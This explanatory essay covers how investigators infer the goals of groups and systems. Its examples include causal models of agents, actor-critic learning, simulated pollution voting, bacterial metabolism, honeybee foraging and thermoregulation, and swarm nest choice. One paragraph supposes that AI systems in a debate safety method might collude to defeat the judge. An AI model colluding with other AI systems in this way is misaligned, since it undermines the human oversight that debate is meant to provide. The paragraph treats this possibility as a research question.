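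Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as a decision rule that is rational for some utility function, whatever the other rules in the model are. They mostly take "rational" to mean a best response. Anything meets this definition with a constant utility function, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also changes when some of the other rules change. A weathervane turns with the wind, but it would follow the same rule in any climate, so it is only a trivial agent.

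Even an iron gate can meet this condition. The gate rusts faster in a wetter climate and then responds less to a push, so it technically qualifies as a non-trivial agent if we give it a constant utility function. To learn anything about a group's goal, an investigator needs a utility function that also predicts how the group's behaviour will change.

The condition is more useful for showing that a group is not an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a strong abstraction, the group's decision can't be a non-trivial agent if two things are true:

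- The rules followed by the parts that make the decision never change in response to other rules.
- The value mapping keeps all the information on which the high-level decision depends.

If the parts' rules stay fixed, the same inputs lead to the same decisions with the same probabilities, whatever else changes. As long as the mapping keeps different inputs distinct, this is also true of the high-level model, so the group's rule stays fixed too.

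A hypothetical welfare office shows why the mapping must not lose information. Its clerks approve every applicant who earns less than £10,000 and refuse everyone else. A high-level model records only whether applicants earn less than £20,000. At first, half of the applicants below £20,000 also earn less than £10,000, so the office approves half of that group. Then a factory closes, and both the proportion and the approval rate rise to 80 per cent. In the high-level model, the office seems to have become more generous in response to hardship, although the clerks are still following the same rule.

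Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind might help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate could fail if the systems colluded. But a trained language model can respond very differently as a conversation develops, even though its weights stay the same. The proposition may apply if the investigator treats the conversation as an input, because the model's rule is then fixed, but it doesn't apply if the investigator treats what the model has picked up from the conversation as part of its rule, because the rule then changes. Even a group of parts with fixed rules can be very good at bringing about a harmful outcome, as long as the environment stays as it was when someone trained or designed them.

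### A pair that wants what neither part wants

Actor-critic algorithms are a common type of reinforcement learning program with two parts. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. The whole program seems to have the goal of maximising the reward itself, although neither part does.

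Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version with one decision, two actions and two possible states. Call the states "sale" and "no sale". If the action leads to a sale with probability s, and the chances of a reward after a sale and after no sale are r₁ and r₀, the most accurate prediction is

predicted reward = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Suppose one action leads to a sale 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent of the time. A sale brings a reward with probability 0.9, and no sale brings one with probability 0.1. The critic predicts a reward probability of 0.26 for the first action and 0.66 for the second, so the actor chooses the second. If the two reward probabilities swap, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first action.

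The high-level model contains a single agent and no critic. The agent calculates the expected reward of each action with the same formula and chooses the action with the highest. It therefore makes the same choice as the pair, whatever the probabilities are. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong abstraction of the pair and that its agent maximises reward.

Their result resolves a puzzle about incentives. Under a standard rule for reading causal diagrams, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have an incentive to influence the state (here, whether a sale happens), yet the program as a whole clearly acts as though it has one. In the high-level, single-agent model the incentive is obvious, because the agent can get more reward only by influencing the state. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the single-agent diagram as an alternative but, according to Jørgensen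 and colleagues, gave no argument for it.

The match depends on the critic predicting perfectly. While the critic is still learning, the actor may choose an action with a lower reward. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models describe equilibria, not the learning that leads to them. The high-level model also can't represent a broken critic. If someone makes the critic predict 1 for the worse action and 0 for the better one, the actor will choose the worse action. This doesn't contradict the proof, because ω doesn't translate changes to the critic. But an engineer who wants to know how the program fails needs the low-level model.

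A group can also fail to be one agent even when its members share a goal. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two partners each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same utility. They get 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. If both choose 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 twice. The low-level model, with two agents, has two possible outcomes, but the high-level model, with one agent, has only one, so the pair is not a single best-responding agent.

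If each partner instead assumes that the other will respond to its choice, both choose 1, and the pair behaves like a single agent. Whether partners with the same goal form one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a group approximates one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each voting on how much their own country should pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

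U_ci = a_ci × q_c − b_ci × q_c² − d_ci × Q²

where q_c is the country's pollution and Q is the world total. The first two terms make citizens want some pollution at home, up to a point, and the third makes them dislike the total. The high-level model gives each country a utility of the same form:

U_c = A_c × q_c − B_c × q_c² − D_c × Q²

If every country chooses its best response to the others, then

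q_c = α_c / 2 − δ_c × Q, where α_c = A_c / B_c and δ_c = D_c / B_c

A country with a high α wants to pollute more, and one with a high δ cuts back more when the world total rises. The interventions reduced citizens' a by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers then tested whether the high-level model could predict the resulting pollution under three voting rules:

- With Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their own a, b and d. Payments between them make honesty the best policy, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
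- With median voting, each country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels.
- With a random dictator, each country picks a citizen at random and acts on that citizen's utility.

The researchers chose the form of the countries' utility in advance and assumed that every outcome was an equilibrium. They also assumed that the interventions changed a country's α but not its δ, because one observed pollution level per country isn't enough to determine both. The assumption about δ is true for VCG voting, but they didn't know whether it would be reasonable for the other rules. For VCG and median voting, they estimated each country's δ from ten interventions that affected only other countries. For the random dictator, they used the average of the citizens' own values of d/b, because random draws would have biased the estimate and they wanted to give the model a better chance.

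The researchers then trained a neural network to map each intervention on the 1,000 citizens to five values of α. They used 1,000 interventions for training and 500 others for testing. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would be the same as without an intervention. The errors below are mean absolute errors summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the high-level model | High-level model compared with baseline |
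|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

If every citizen's parameters were in the middle of their ranges, the world total would be about 8.3 before any intervention. The error is less than 1 per cent of that total for VCG and about 2 per cent for median voting.

For VCG voting, we know without a simulation that the countries act as single agents. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form used in the high-level model, so the remaining error comes from the neural network. Under median voting, a different citizen can become the median as the world total changes, because citizens who care more about the total change their preferred level faster than others. The country then acts on slightly different preferences, which a fixed δ can't fully capture.

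The random dictator produces large errors because the citizens differ so much. In a given country, one citizen's a/b can be almost three and a half times another's, while a typical intervention lowers a by only about a tenth, so the outcome depends far more on who is drawn than on the intervention. Every country still follows a single person's goal on each occasion, and an observer who knew who the dictators were could predict the outcome well. The errors show that no stable goal predicts what such a country will do from the intervention alone.

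The good result for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks, because setting α_c to 2 × (q_c + δ_c × Q) makes the high-level formula fit any set of pollution levels exactly, for any δ. The network could also use the interventions in every country to calculate each country's α. A network that predicted pollution directly, without treating countries as agents, might have done just as well, and the baseline doesn't test this.

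A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. If the model still predicted how one country responds to a change in another, that would be evidence that each country acts on its own preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

### Whether the goal is in the system or in the model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They say that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

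One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the same behaviour will often fit both versions.

MacDermott and colleagues studied a program that crossed a grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region. When the region covered four squares, the program's best policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was optimising and 35.4 for another reward found by search. The program always headed for the nearest squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its true goal did.

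The choice of what to measure matters just as much. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the goal can refer to the system's own actions. This is like saying that the town committee wants to decide exactly as it has decided. But if the observer leaves out the outcome that a system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low.

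Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the usual single-agent models fail when agents interact. They imagine two mice on a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows where it is, but both can smell the cheese and watch each other, and they move at the same time. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will do, and so on. Before calculating anything, the observer has to assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing. Even then, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

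Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system won't solve the problem either, because systems with different internal mechanisms can pursue the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify the task from a network's weights, but these programs did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since reading raw weights is only one way to look inside a network, and they accept that the kind of program they used may explain the failure.

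### What an engineer needs from the model

An engineer can accept much of this criticism and still use the measures. Someone who wants to correct a committee's decisions needs to know what the committee will do after a change, such as a new member or a new price. If a single-agent model predicts this correctly, it is useful whether or not the committee has a goal in any deeper sense. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions behind them and apply them only where appropriate.

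This largely answers the point about specific and general goals, since the ambiguity does no harm when every version of the goal leads to the same result. If a trap will use cheddar, it doesn't matter whether the mouse would also run to mozzarella. If the difference does matter, the engineer can test it by putting mozzarella in the trap. Differences that nobody has thought of remain a problem, because they can become important when circumstances change unexpectedly.

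The reply only partly resolves the case of the two mice. An intervention can often replace long reasoning about what each mouse thinks. For example, if the first mouse goes straight to the cheese when it is alone, its sense of smell is fine and it was probably bluffing. Jørgensen and colleagues' models can also represent policies that depend on each other, as the pollution model does. But the countries in that model have utilities simple enough for a short formula to give the equilibrium, and the observer still has to assume how the members reason. The equilibria of a hundred AI agents that bluff, learn and form alliances might be impossible to work out, and the engineer would then have to run the system to see what it does.

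Running the test can be dangerous, so Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulations. But they admit that a simulation that is realistic today may not be later, because the way people use AI agents keeps changing. An engineer who reports a group's goal should therefore also report the changes under which the model has made correct predictions. For example, the engineer might report that the committee maximises households minus cost, and that this held when any one member was replaced and when prices doubled. A colleague who is about to change the voting rule will then know that the claim needs testing again.

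## Comparing candidate goals by how well each predicts measurements

Biologists can measure what a cell or a beehive does, but they can rarely watch it choose between two clearly defined options, the way a committee does. They therefore list goals it might have, calculate what a system pursuing each goal would do within known limits, and check which prediction is closest to the measurements.

### Predicting the flows in a cell

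A cell's metabolism is the network of chemical reactions that turns food into energy and new cell material. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up these reactions, respond only to the molecules around them. Flux balance analysis (FBA) calculates how fast every reaction would run if the network as a whole pursued a given goal:

maximise c · v, subject to S v = 0 and lb ≤ v ≤ ub

- v lists the fluxes, which are the speeds of the reactions.
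- S has a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. Each entry says how much of the substance one unit of the reaction makes, or uses up if the number is negative.
- S v = 0 means that the cell makes every internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it.
- lb and ub are the lowest and highest flux that each reaction can have.
- c gives each reaction's weight in the goal, and c · v adds up the fluxes multiplied by their weights.

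If the goal is growth, c is usually 1 for an artificial reaction that consumes building blocks in the proportions found in real cells, and 0 for every other reaction. *FBApro* (2026) notes that without the bounds, the score could rise without limit if all the fluxes grew together.

A hypothetical cell has one internal substance, sugar, and three reactions. It takes in up to 10 units of sugar an hour (v₁), burns some for energy (v₂) and builds the rest into new cell material (v₃). It must burn at least 2 units an hour to stay alive, and the example ignores the energy needed for building. S is the single row (1, −1, −1), so S v = 0 means v₁ = v₂ + v₃.

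| Goal | Weights c | Taken in | Burned | Built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Energy | (0, 1, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Measuring how much sugar the cell burns would distinguish these two goals. But sometimes several sets of fluxes achieve a goal equally well. For example, if a nitrogen shortage limits building to 4 units, a cell whose only goal is growth can build 4 units whether it burns 2 units of sugar or 6.

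### Eleven goals for one bacterium

Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, compared 11 objectives in six growth conditions. They tested each objective alone and with each of eight sets of extra constraints, for 99 combinations. Ten ratios at the branching points of their 98-reaction network were enough to describe how the flows divided. They compared the predicted ratios with ratios measured by feeding the bacteria sugar containing a heavy form of carbon and tracing where the carbon went.

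No objective predicted the measurements best in every case. The table shows which did best in each case without extra constraints. "Energy" here means ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell.

| Growing conditions | Best objective |
|---|---|
| Plenty of glucose, with oxygen | Most ATP per unit of flux |
| Plenty of glucose, with nitrate instead of oxygen | Most ATP per unit of flux |
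| Plenty of glucose, with neither | The main objectives did about equally well |
| Scarce glucose, slow growth | Most ATP or most growth per unit of glucose |
| Scarce glucose, fast growth | Most ATP or most growth per unit of glucose |
| Scarce ammonium | Most ATP or most growth per unit of glucose |

"ATP per unit of flux" divides ATP production by the sum of the squared fluxes. The sum is a rough stand-in for the resources needed to make enzymes, so this objective favours short routes that need few of them. With plenty of glucose and oxygen, E. coli turned 58 per cent of its acetyl-coenzyme A, a substance at a major branching point in metabolism, into acetate and secreted it. Acetate still contains usable energy, so a cell maximising ATP from its glucose would have kept it. When glucose was scarce, the bacteria secreted no measurable acetate, and ATP per unit of flux became "basically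 useless" as a predictor without extra constraints.

The comparison was not quite even, because Schuetz and colleagues fixed growth at its measured rate for every objective except the two that maximised growth. If the invented cell sought energy, fixing building at its measured value would determine everything else it did, so the energy goal would fit perfectly. The real network could still behave in many ways with growth fixed, but the growth rate was supplied for the energy objectives and had to be predicted from the growth objectives.

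None of these objectives kept predicting the measurements well when the food supply changed. Either the bacterium pursues different goals when food is plentiful and when it is scarce, or its real goal was not among those tested.

### Several goals, or one goal under different limits

Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012), in *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, proposed that bacteria trade off several goals against each other. They first compared 54 single goals with 44 sets of measured fluxes and found that five of the goals fitted under some conditions. No pair of these five could describe all 44 sets, but a group of three could: maximizing ATP per unit of food, maximizing growth per unit of food, and minimizing total flux.

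With three goals, the best compromises form a surface, called the Pareto surface, on which a cell can improve on one goal only by losing on another. All 44 measured sets of fluxes lay within 0.025 units of this surface, on a scale where each goal runs from 0 to 1. Randomly generated fluxes lay much further away on average.

Being near the surface is a looser requirement than matching a single prediction. In the invented cell, every division of 10 units of sugar between burning and building is a best compromise between energy and growth, as long as the cell burns at least 2 units. The surface therefore excludes cells that waste sugar but doesn't predict how the others will divide theirs. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues also chose their three objectives because they fitted these measurements.

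Their next result is stronger because it tested a prediction about other bacteria. The measured cells were slightly below the surface, where they needed smaller changes in flux to switch to another food supply. This suggested that evolution favours cells that can switch easily. In an earlier experiment, E. coli grown for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate had evolved into two types, one that switched quickly between the foods and one that switched slowly. The hypothesis predicted that the quick type would have more similar fluxes on the two foods. Measurements of 15 clones confirmed this, and also showed that the slow type needed larger changes in flux than its ancestor. An objective that scores a cell in one condition at a time can't represent a preference for easy switching.

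A single goal might still explain much of the difference between scarce and plentiful food. FBA's "growth" objective maximises growth per unit of food, whereas natural selection often rewards growth per hour. *A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli's decision between fermentation and respiration* adds the cost of making proteins to the model. Maximising the growth rate is then equivalent to minimising

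protein cost + w × carbon taken in per unit of growth

where w measures how much protein the cell must devote to bringing in carbon. When food is scarce, w is high and a fast-growing cell has to be thrifty. When food is plentiful, it can save protein by using a wasteful route. The same goal of growing quickly can therefore look like two different goals to an observer who leaves out the cost of proteins.

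### Working backwards from measured fluxes

Testing a list of candidate goals can find the right one only if someone has thought to include it. Inverse methods instead estimate the weights c from the measurements. ObjFind, an early example published by Anthony Burgard and Costas Maranas in 2003, looks for the weights whose optimal fluxes are closest to the measured ones. The calculation is difficult because every new guess at the weights changes the optimal fluxes, and the search can stop at weights that are better than those nearby but not the best overall.

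*Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* (Zhao, Stettner and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem with a method called invFBA. It finds all the sets of weights that minimize the gap between the measured fluxes' score and the best possible score under those weights. The weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero. From these sets, invFBA picks one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually leaves only a few reactions in the goal. Both steps are linear programs, so a computer can reliably find the best answer.

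Many different goals often fit the same measurements. Suppose an observer measures the invented cell taking in 10 units of sugar, burning 2 and building 8. Maximising growth explains this, but so does maximising sugar intake, with weights of (1, 0, 0), a goal the cell would meet equally well by burning all 10 units. Zhao and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a large model of E. coli. They simulated bacteria that maximised growth on the nutrient succinate, and invFBA correctly recovered growth as a possible goal, but maximising succinate intake fitted equally well.

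If the cell instead burns 6 units and builds 4, only equal weights on burning and building fit perfectly. Like a constant reward, equal weights make every division of the sugar equally good, so they don't explain why the cell divides it this way. Measurement error can easily produce data like this. In the simulations, invFBA stopped recovering the growth goal once errors reached somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent of the overall size of the fluxes.

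Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to E. coli from a laboratory experiment in which the bacteria evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations. Infinitely many goals fitted each strain, but maximising growth alone fitted neither the ancestor nor any of its descendants. The possible weights on growth and respiration still separated strains that secreted a lot of acetate from those that secreted little. The sizes of the weights are hard to compare directly because the fluxes have different units. Growth is typically around 1 per hour, while glucose intake is often around 20 in its own units, so equal weights would make glucose intake count far more than growth.

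*CellTarget* (Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi, 2026) starts with a guess at the weights, calculates the best fluxes for those weights, compares these fluxes with the measured ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Unlike invFBA, it doesn't need measurements of every flux. In Chinese hamster ovary cells, including cells that produce antibodies, it predicted the measured fluxes better than a version of ObjFind.

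Yet the data didn't identify a single goal. For growing, antibody-producing cells, a model with 144 reactions gave high weights to growth, antibody production and glutamine intake. A much larger model gave a large weight only to glutamine intake and predicted the fluxes just as well. Including more reactions in the goal didn't improve the fit. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the constraints matter more for accurate predictions than the exact goal. Since they also derived the bounds on the fluxes from the experimental data, part of the good fit came from the bounds.

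### Honeybees that leave room in their crops

A beehive offers a case with only two candidates and much simpler behaviour. A honeybee carries nectar home in her crop, a pouch that holds the nectar from about 55 of the artificial flowers used in one experiment. Bees often fly home with room to spare, even when the flowers are still full. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, asked which of these quantities would explain this:

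rate = (energy collected − energy spent) / time

efficiency = (energy collected − energy spent) / energy spent

They trained 12 bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. The flowers refilled after each visit, and a sliding cover controlled how long a bee had to fly before she could land on another. The model assumed that flying takes more energy with a heavier load, so each extra flower adds the same amount of nectar but requires more energy than the one before. With 20 seconds between flowers, the model predicted that a bee maximising her rate would visit 55 flowers before going home, while a bee maximising efficiency would visit 19.

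The bees' loads were close to the efficiency model's predictions, although the fit was worse for long flights between flowers. When the researchers calculated a separate prediction for each bee, the loads differed clearly from the rate model's predictions but not significantly from the efficiency model's. Doubling or halving the assumed energy use didn't change which model fitted better.

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggest why a bee would bring food home more slowly than she could. A worker's ability to fly wears out with use, so spending energy on flight uses up part of her working life. If the colony can raise only so many workers in a season, it will collect the most food when each worker gets the most food from her limited flying. Their equations and average measurements give the following figures for the two loads.

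| | 19 flowers per trip | 55 flowers per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Net energy per second | 0.20 joules | 0.25 joules |
| Net energy per joule spent | 9.9 joules | 8.7 joules |
| Net energy from 1,000 joules spent | 9,900 joules | 8,700 joules |
| Time needed to spend 1,000 joules | Nearly 14 hours | About 10 hours |

A colony short of workers should favour the smaller load, while one short of foraging hours should favour the larger. Both colonies could have the same goal of collecting as much food as possible over the season. Efficiency would then describe how a worker should behave on each trip to serve that goal, given the colony's limits.

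Later research casts doubt on the result. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees carrying the same load used more energy when the food source gave a higher rate of reward, and suggests that energy use depends on the motivation this reward creates rather than on the weight carried. If carrying weight takes no extra energy, the 1985 equations predict a full crop under both goals, so neither goal explains why the bees stop early. *Honeybee economics* could not confirm that bees raise their efficiency at a food source by filling their crops only partly. When sugar solution flowed without limit, efficiency rose with the amount they drank. The 1985 comparison also left out another proposal, that bees return early to exchange information about other food.

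The answer also doesn't carry over easily to other bees. Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, reanalysed several studies and found that rate and efficiency predicted bumblebees' behaviour equally well. They recommend that future experiments test situations where the two predictions differ.

### When a wrong constraint rescues a wrong goal

The honeybee result depends on an assumption about how much energy a bee uses to carry nectar, and assumptions like this can determine which goal predicts best. Suppose the invented cell burns 6 units of sugar and builds with 4. Neither goal predicted this, but either can if the observer changes a constraint. A cell that maximises growth will divide its sugar this way if it must burn 6 units to stay alive instead of 2. A cell that maximises energy will do the same if it must use at least 4 units to replace damaged parts.

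A richer food supply would help distinguish the two goals, but more data of the same kind would not. Given 12 units of food, a growth-seeking cell would burn 6 and build with 6, while an energy-seeking cell would burn 8 and build with 4. Separately measuring how much food the cell must burn to stay alive would also help.

In the E. coli study, maximising growth per unit of glucose failed to predict the acetate that the bacteria secreted when food was plentiful. It did predict the acetate once Schuetz and colleagues limited how much oxygen the cells could use, because a cell short of oxygen can't burn all its food completely. But under one common assumption about how much ATP the cell gets from oxygen, a good fit required a limit of 5 to 7 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, while experiments put the real limit between 11.5 and about 15. Maximising ATP per unit of flux needed no oxygen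 limit to fit the data when food was plentiful, but adding all the extra constraints together made it fit when glucose was scarce too.

An investigator who adds constraints until a favourite goal fits learns little about the goal. It is safer to measure the constraints first, apply the same ones to every candidate and check whether small changes in them affect which candidate fits best.

### Whether anything is optimal

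All these methods assume that the system is good at pursuing something. The best-known attack on this assumption in biology is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome, and putting a dome on round arches always creates them. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, artists decorated these existing spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches around them.

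Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists too often split an organism into separate traits and assume that natural selection perfected each one for some purpose. When one explanation fails, they propose another purpose and rarely ask whether the trait is a side effect, an accident or a leftover from an ancestor. Inferring a metabolic goal could lead to the same mistake. When Zhao and colleagues applied invFBA to a bacterium that secretes pyruvate, secretion could have a large weight in the inferred goal. They warn that the bacterium may secrete pyruvate only because it takes in food faster than it can process it.

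John Maynard Smith, who helped to develop optimality models, had already defended them in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978), and he and Geoffrey Parker restated the defence in 1990. They said that such models assume that nature optimises and test only more specific claims, such as what an animal can do and what it maximises. If bees' loads don't match the predictions, the modeller learns that at least one of these claims is wrong. Maynard Smith admitted that the search for functions could turn into a test of the researcher's ingenuity.

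This defence works well when researchers already have good reason to think that selection has shaped a behaviour. It helps less when they are asking whether a system has a goal at all, because the method assumes that it does. They then need a comparison with systems that have no goal, which the random fluxes in the 2012 study provide. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues also studied another bacterium, Bacillus subtilis, and found that mutants with strongly altered fluxes fell significantly further below the Pareto surface than normal strains. If the surface were only a by-product of the network's chemistry, there would be less reason to expect mutations to move cells away from it.

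Even then, the winning goal is only the best one on the list. *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs* (Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran, 2025) points out that many cells in an adult animal hardly grow. Muscle cells produce ATP to contract, brain cells use energy to maintain their electrical activity, and early embryos may keep their metabolism low to avoid damage. If an investigator tested the 11 E. coli objectives on a neuron, one would still come first, even if none predicted the measurements well. Investigators should therefore report how large the winner's errors are compared with the measurement errors, as well as how much larger the other candidates' errors were.

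## Disturbing the system to see what it restores

An intervention can distinguish between possible goals that fit the same measurements. An investigator can make the change or find a case where something else made it. Causal models of groups define such interventions formally, but William Powers, an American engineer who developed perceptual control theory, offered a simpler procedure. His theory holds that living things act to keep what they perceive close to a desired value.

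Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, draws a loop in which the system's output and outside disturbances both affect the controlled quantity. A sensor measures the quantity, a comparator subtracts the measurement from a reference signal, which represents the desired value, and the difference drives the output. An observer can't see the reference signal but can estimate it by disturbing the quantity and watching where it settles.

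### Testing the temperature of a beehive

Suppose the air outside a hive is at 20 °C and the bees' heat has warmed the brood nest, where young bees develop, to 35 °C. The colony might be burning honey at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to temperature, protecting the brood from cold but not from heat, or holding the nest at 35 °C. All three explanations fit on a mild day, but they predict different nest temperatures in other weather.

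| Air outside | Steady heat production | Protection from cold only | Holding the nest at 35 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 35 °C | 35 °C | 35 °C |
| 10 °C | 25 °C | 35 °C | 35 °C |
| 45 °C | 60 °C | 45 °C | 35 °C |

Powers's test for the controlled variable has four basic steps:

1. Propose a variable. The investigator guesses that the colony controls the temperature of the brood nest.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it. In a room at 10 °C, the nest would cool by 10 degrees if the bees went on producing the same heat.
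3. Apply the disturbance, by moving the hive into the cold room and waiting.
4. Compare the actual change with the predicted one. If the nest has cooled to 34.5 °C, it has moved by half a degree instead of ten.

The colony has then cancelled most of the disturbance:

share cancelled = 1 − (actual change / predicted change) = 1 − (0.5 / 10) = 95 per cent

If the nest had cooled to 25 °C, the share would be zero and the guess would be wrong. A share of 50 per cent might mean that the colony controls something related, such as the temperature of a single comb. The prediction in the second step is easy to get wrong because thick walls and full honeycombs slow cooling. One remedy is to put an electric heater in an empty hive of the same kind and measure how far the hive cools.

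If the temperature changes only a little, the investigator must also look for the action that opposed the disturbance, here extra heating, and for a way the system could sense the temperature. Interfering with either should let the temperature drift.

Records of an undisturbed hive can mislead an observer about which variable the bees are controlling. Over a month of changeable weather, the bees' heating would vary with the temperature outside, while the nest stayed near 35 °C. Heating would correlate strongly with the outside temperature and hardly at all with the nest temperature, which is what the bees are controlling. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists as a prediction of Powers's theory that when control is good, there should be no reliable statistical relationship between what a system perceives and what it does.

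Real colonies do about as well as the one in the example. While raising brood, they usually keep the centre of the nest between 33 and 36 °C. They warm it by working their flight muscles without beating their wings, and cool it by fanning and by spreading water to evaporate. In the 1950s the German biologist Martin Lindauer put a hive in full sun on a lava field near Salerno in Italy. The temperature outside reached about 60 °C, but the nest stayed near 35 °C as long as the bees could fetch water.

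Julia Jones and colleagues found in 2004 that worker bees with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures, and that colonies whose workers had many fathers kept their nest temperatures steadier than colonies whose workers had a single father. To see why, suppose a hundred workers all start fanning at 36 °C. None of them fan at 35.9 °C and all of them fan at 36.1 °C, so the nest overcools and then warms up again. If their starting points are spread evenly between 35 and 37 °C, 45 workers fan at 35.9 °C and 55 at 36.1 °C, so the response is gradual. The temperature the colony settles at depends on all the workers' starting points, so no bee sets it for the others, and it need not match any one worker's starting point.

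### Why a marble in a bowl passes

A marble in a bowl would also pass the four steps. If someone pushes it three centimetres up the side and lets go, it rolls back to the bottom, which cancels the whole disturbance. On a flat table, it would have stayed where it was pushed. Gravity and the shape of the bowl fully explain the marble's return, so we don't need to assume it has a goal.

Other disturbances show how the marble differs from the bees. If someone tilts the bowl, the marble settles at the new lowest point and stays there. A steady wind holds the marble off centre for as long as it blows, while a colony in steady cold keeps its nest warm. The marble also returns using only the energy the push gave it, but bees in a cold hive burn honey they stored earlier.

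Varying the starting point doesn't distinguish a goal-directed system from a marble in a bowl. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour by the way many starting states lead to the same end. She points out that one trip across town doesn't show that a car drives itself; it must also arrive from arbitrary starting points and in varied traffic. But a marble reaches the bottom of its bowl from any point on the side, so it would meet this definition as well.

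Samengo accepts that her definition covers some strange cases, because the observer decides what counts as the system. She uses the physicists' thought experiment of a demon that guards a door between two chambers and lets gas molecules through in only one direction. An observer who leaves out the demon could say that the gas's goal is to shrink into one chamber, and would predict its behaviour well until the demon stopped. She argues that people ascribe purposes when the real source of order is hidden or too difficult to describe. For the marble, that source is the bowl, which anyone can see.

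Evidence for a goal is stronger when different disturbances call for different responses. The slope of the bowl pushes the marble back in the same way every time, but bees have to produce heat with their muscles when it is cold and use water when it is hot. The evidence is stronger still when the system finds a new route after someone blocks the usual one. William James made this point in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn towards a magnet press against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo looks for a way over or round a wall that separates him from Juliet.

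It also helps if the target can change while the system's abilities stay the same. A colony's nest temperature varies much more when it has no brood, and in winter the centre of the cluster can fall well below 30 °C. The bees could keep it warmer, as they do when there is brood. This suggests refining the original guess to say that the colony controls the temperature of its brood.

A house with heating, air conditioning and an adjustable thermostat would pass most of these tests, though Kenton and colleagues would not count the thermostat as an agent. The tests can identify an outcome that a system maintains and the disturbances it can withstand. They don't show that the system would still maintain that outcome if someone rewired the heater.

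### Swarms choosing a home

When a honeybee colony splits, thousands of bees leave with a queen and cluster in the open while scouts look for a cavity to nest in. A scout that finds one advertises it with a waggle dance, showing other bees where to fly. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how reliably swarms pick the best site. They set out nest boxes on Appledore Island in Maine, which is nearly treeless and has few natural nest sites to compete with the boxes.

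The researchers first needed a box that bees would find acceptable but not ideal. Earlier work had shown that bees like a 40-litre cavity with an entrance of 15 square centimetres. In three trials, swarms preferred this box to a 15-litre one with the same entrance. They then widened the larger box's entrance to 60 square centimetres. Scouts deserted it, and each swarm chose the smaller box, one of them within an hour.

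In the main experiment, each of five swarms could choose from five boxes, all with the small entrance. One box held 40 litres and the others held 15. The 40-litre box stood in a different place in each trial, and the people counting scouts didn't know which box it was. The researchers kept each queen in a cage at the starting point, so no swarm moved in, and they counted the direction of take-off as the swarm's choice. Four swarms chose the 40-litre box and one chose a 15-litre box. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1 per cent of the time.

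Two simpler goals don't fit these results. A swarm that took the first acceptable site would have chosen a 15-litre box in every trial. In the first trial, scouts found one nearly four hours before they found the good box, and in the second, many bees were already visiting one when scouts found the good box. The main experiment alone could not exclude the goal of finding the largest cavity, because the boxes differed only in volume and a swarm with that goal would also have chosen the good box. The earlier trials exclude it, because such a swarm would have stayed with the 40-litre box after the researchers widened the entrance.

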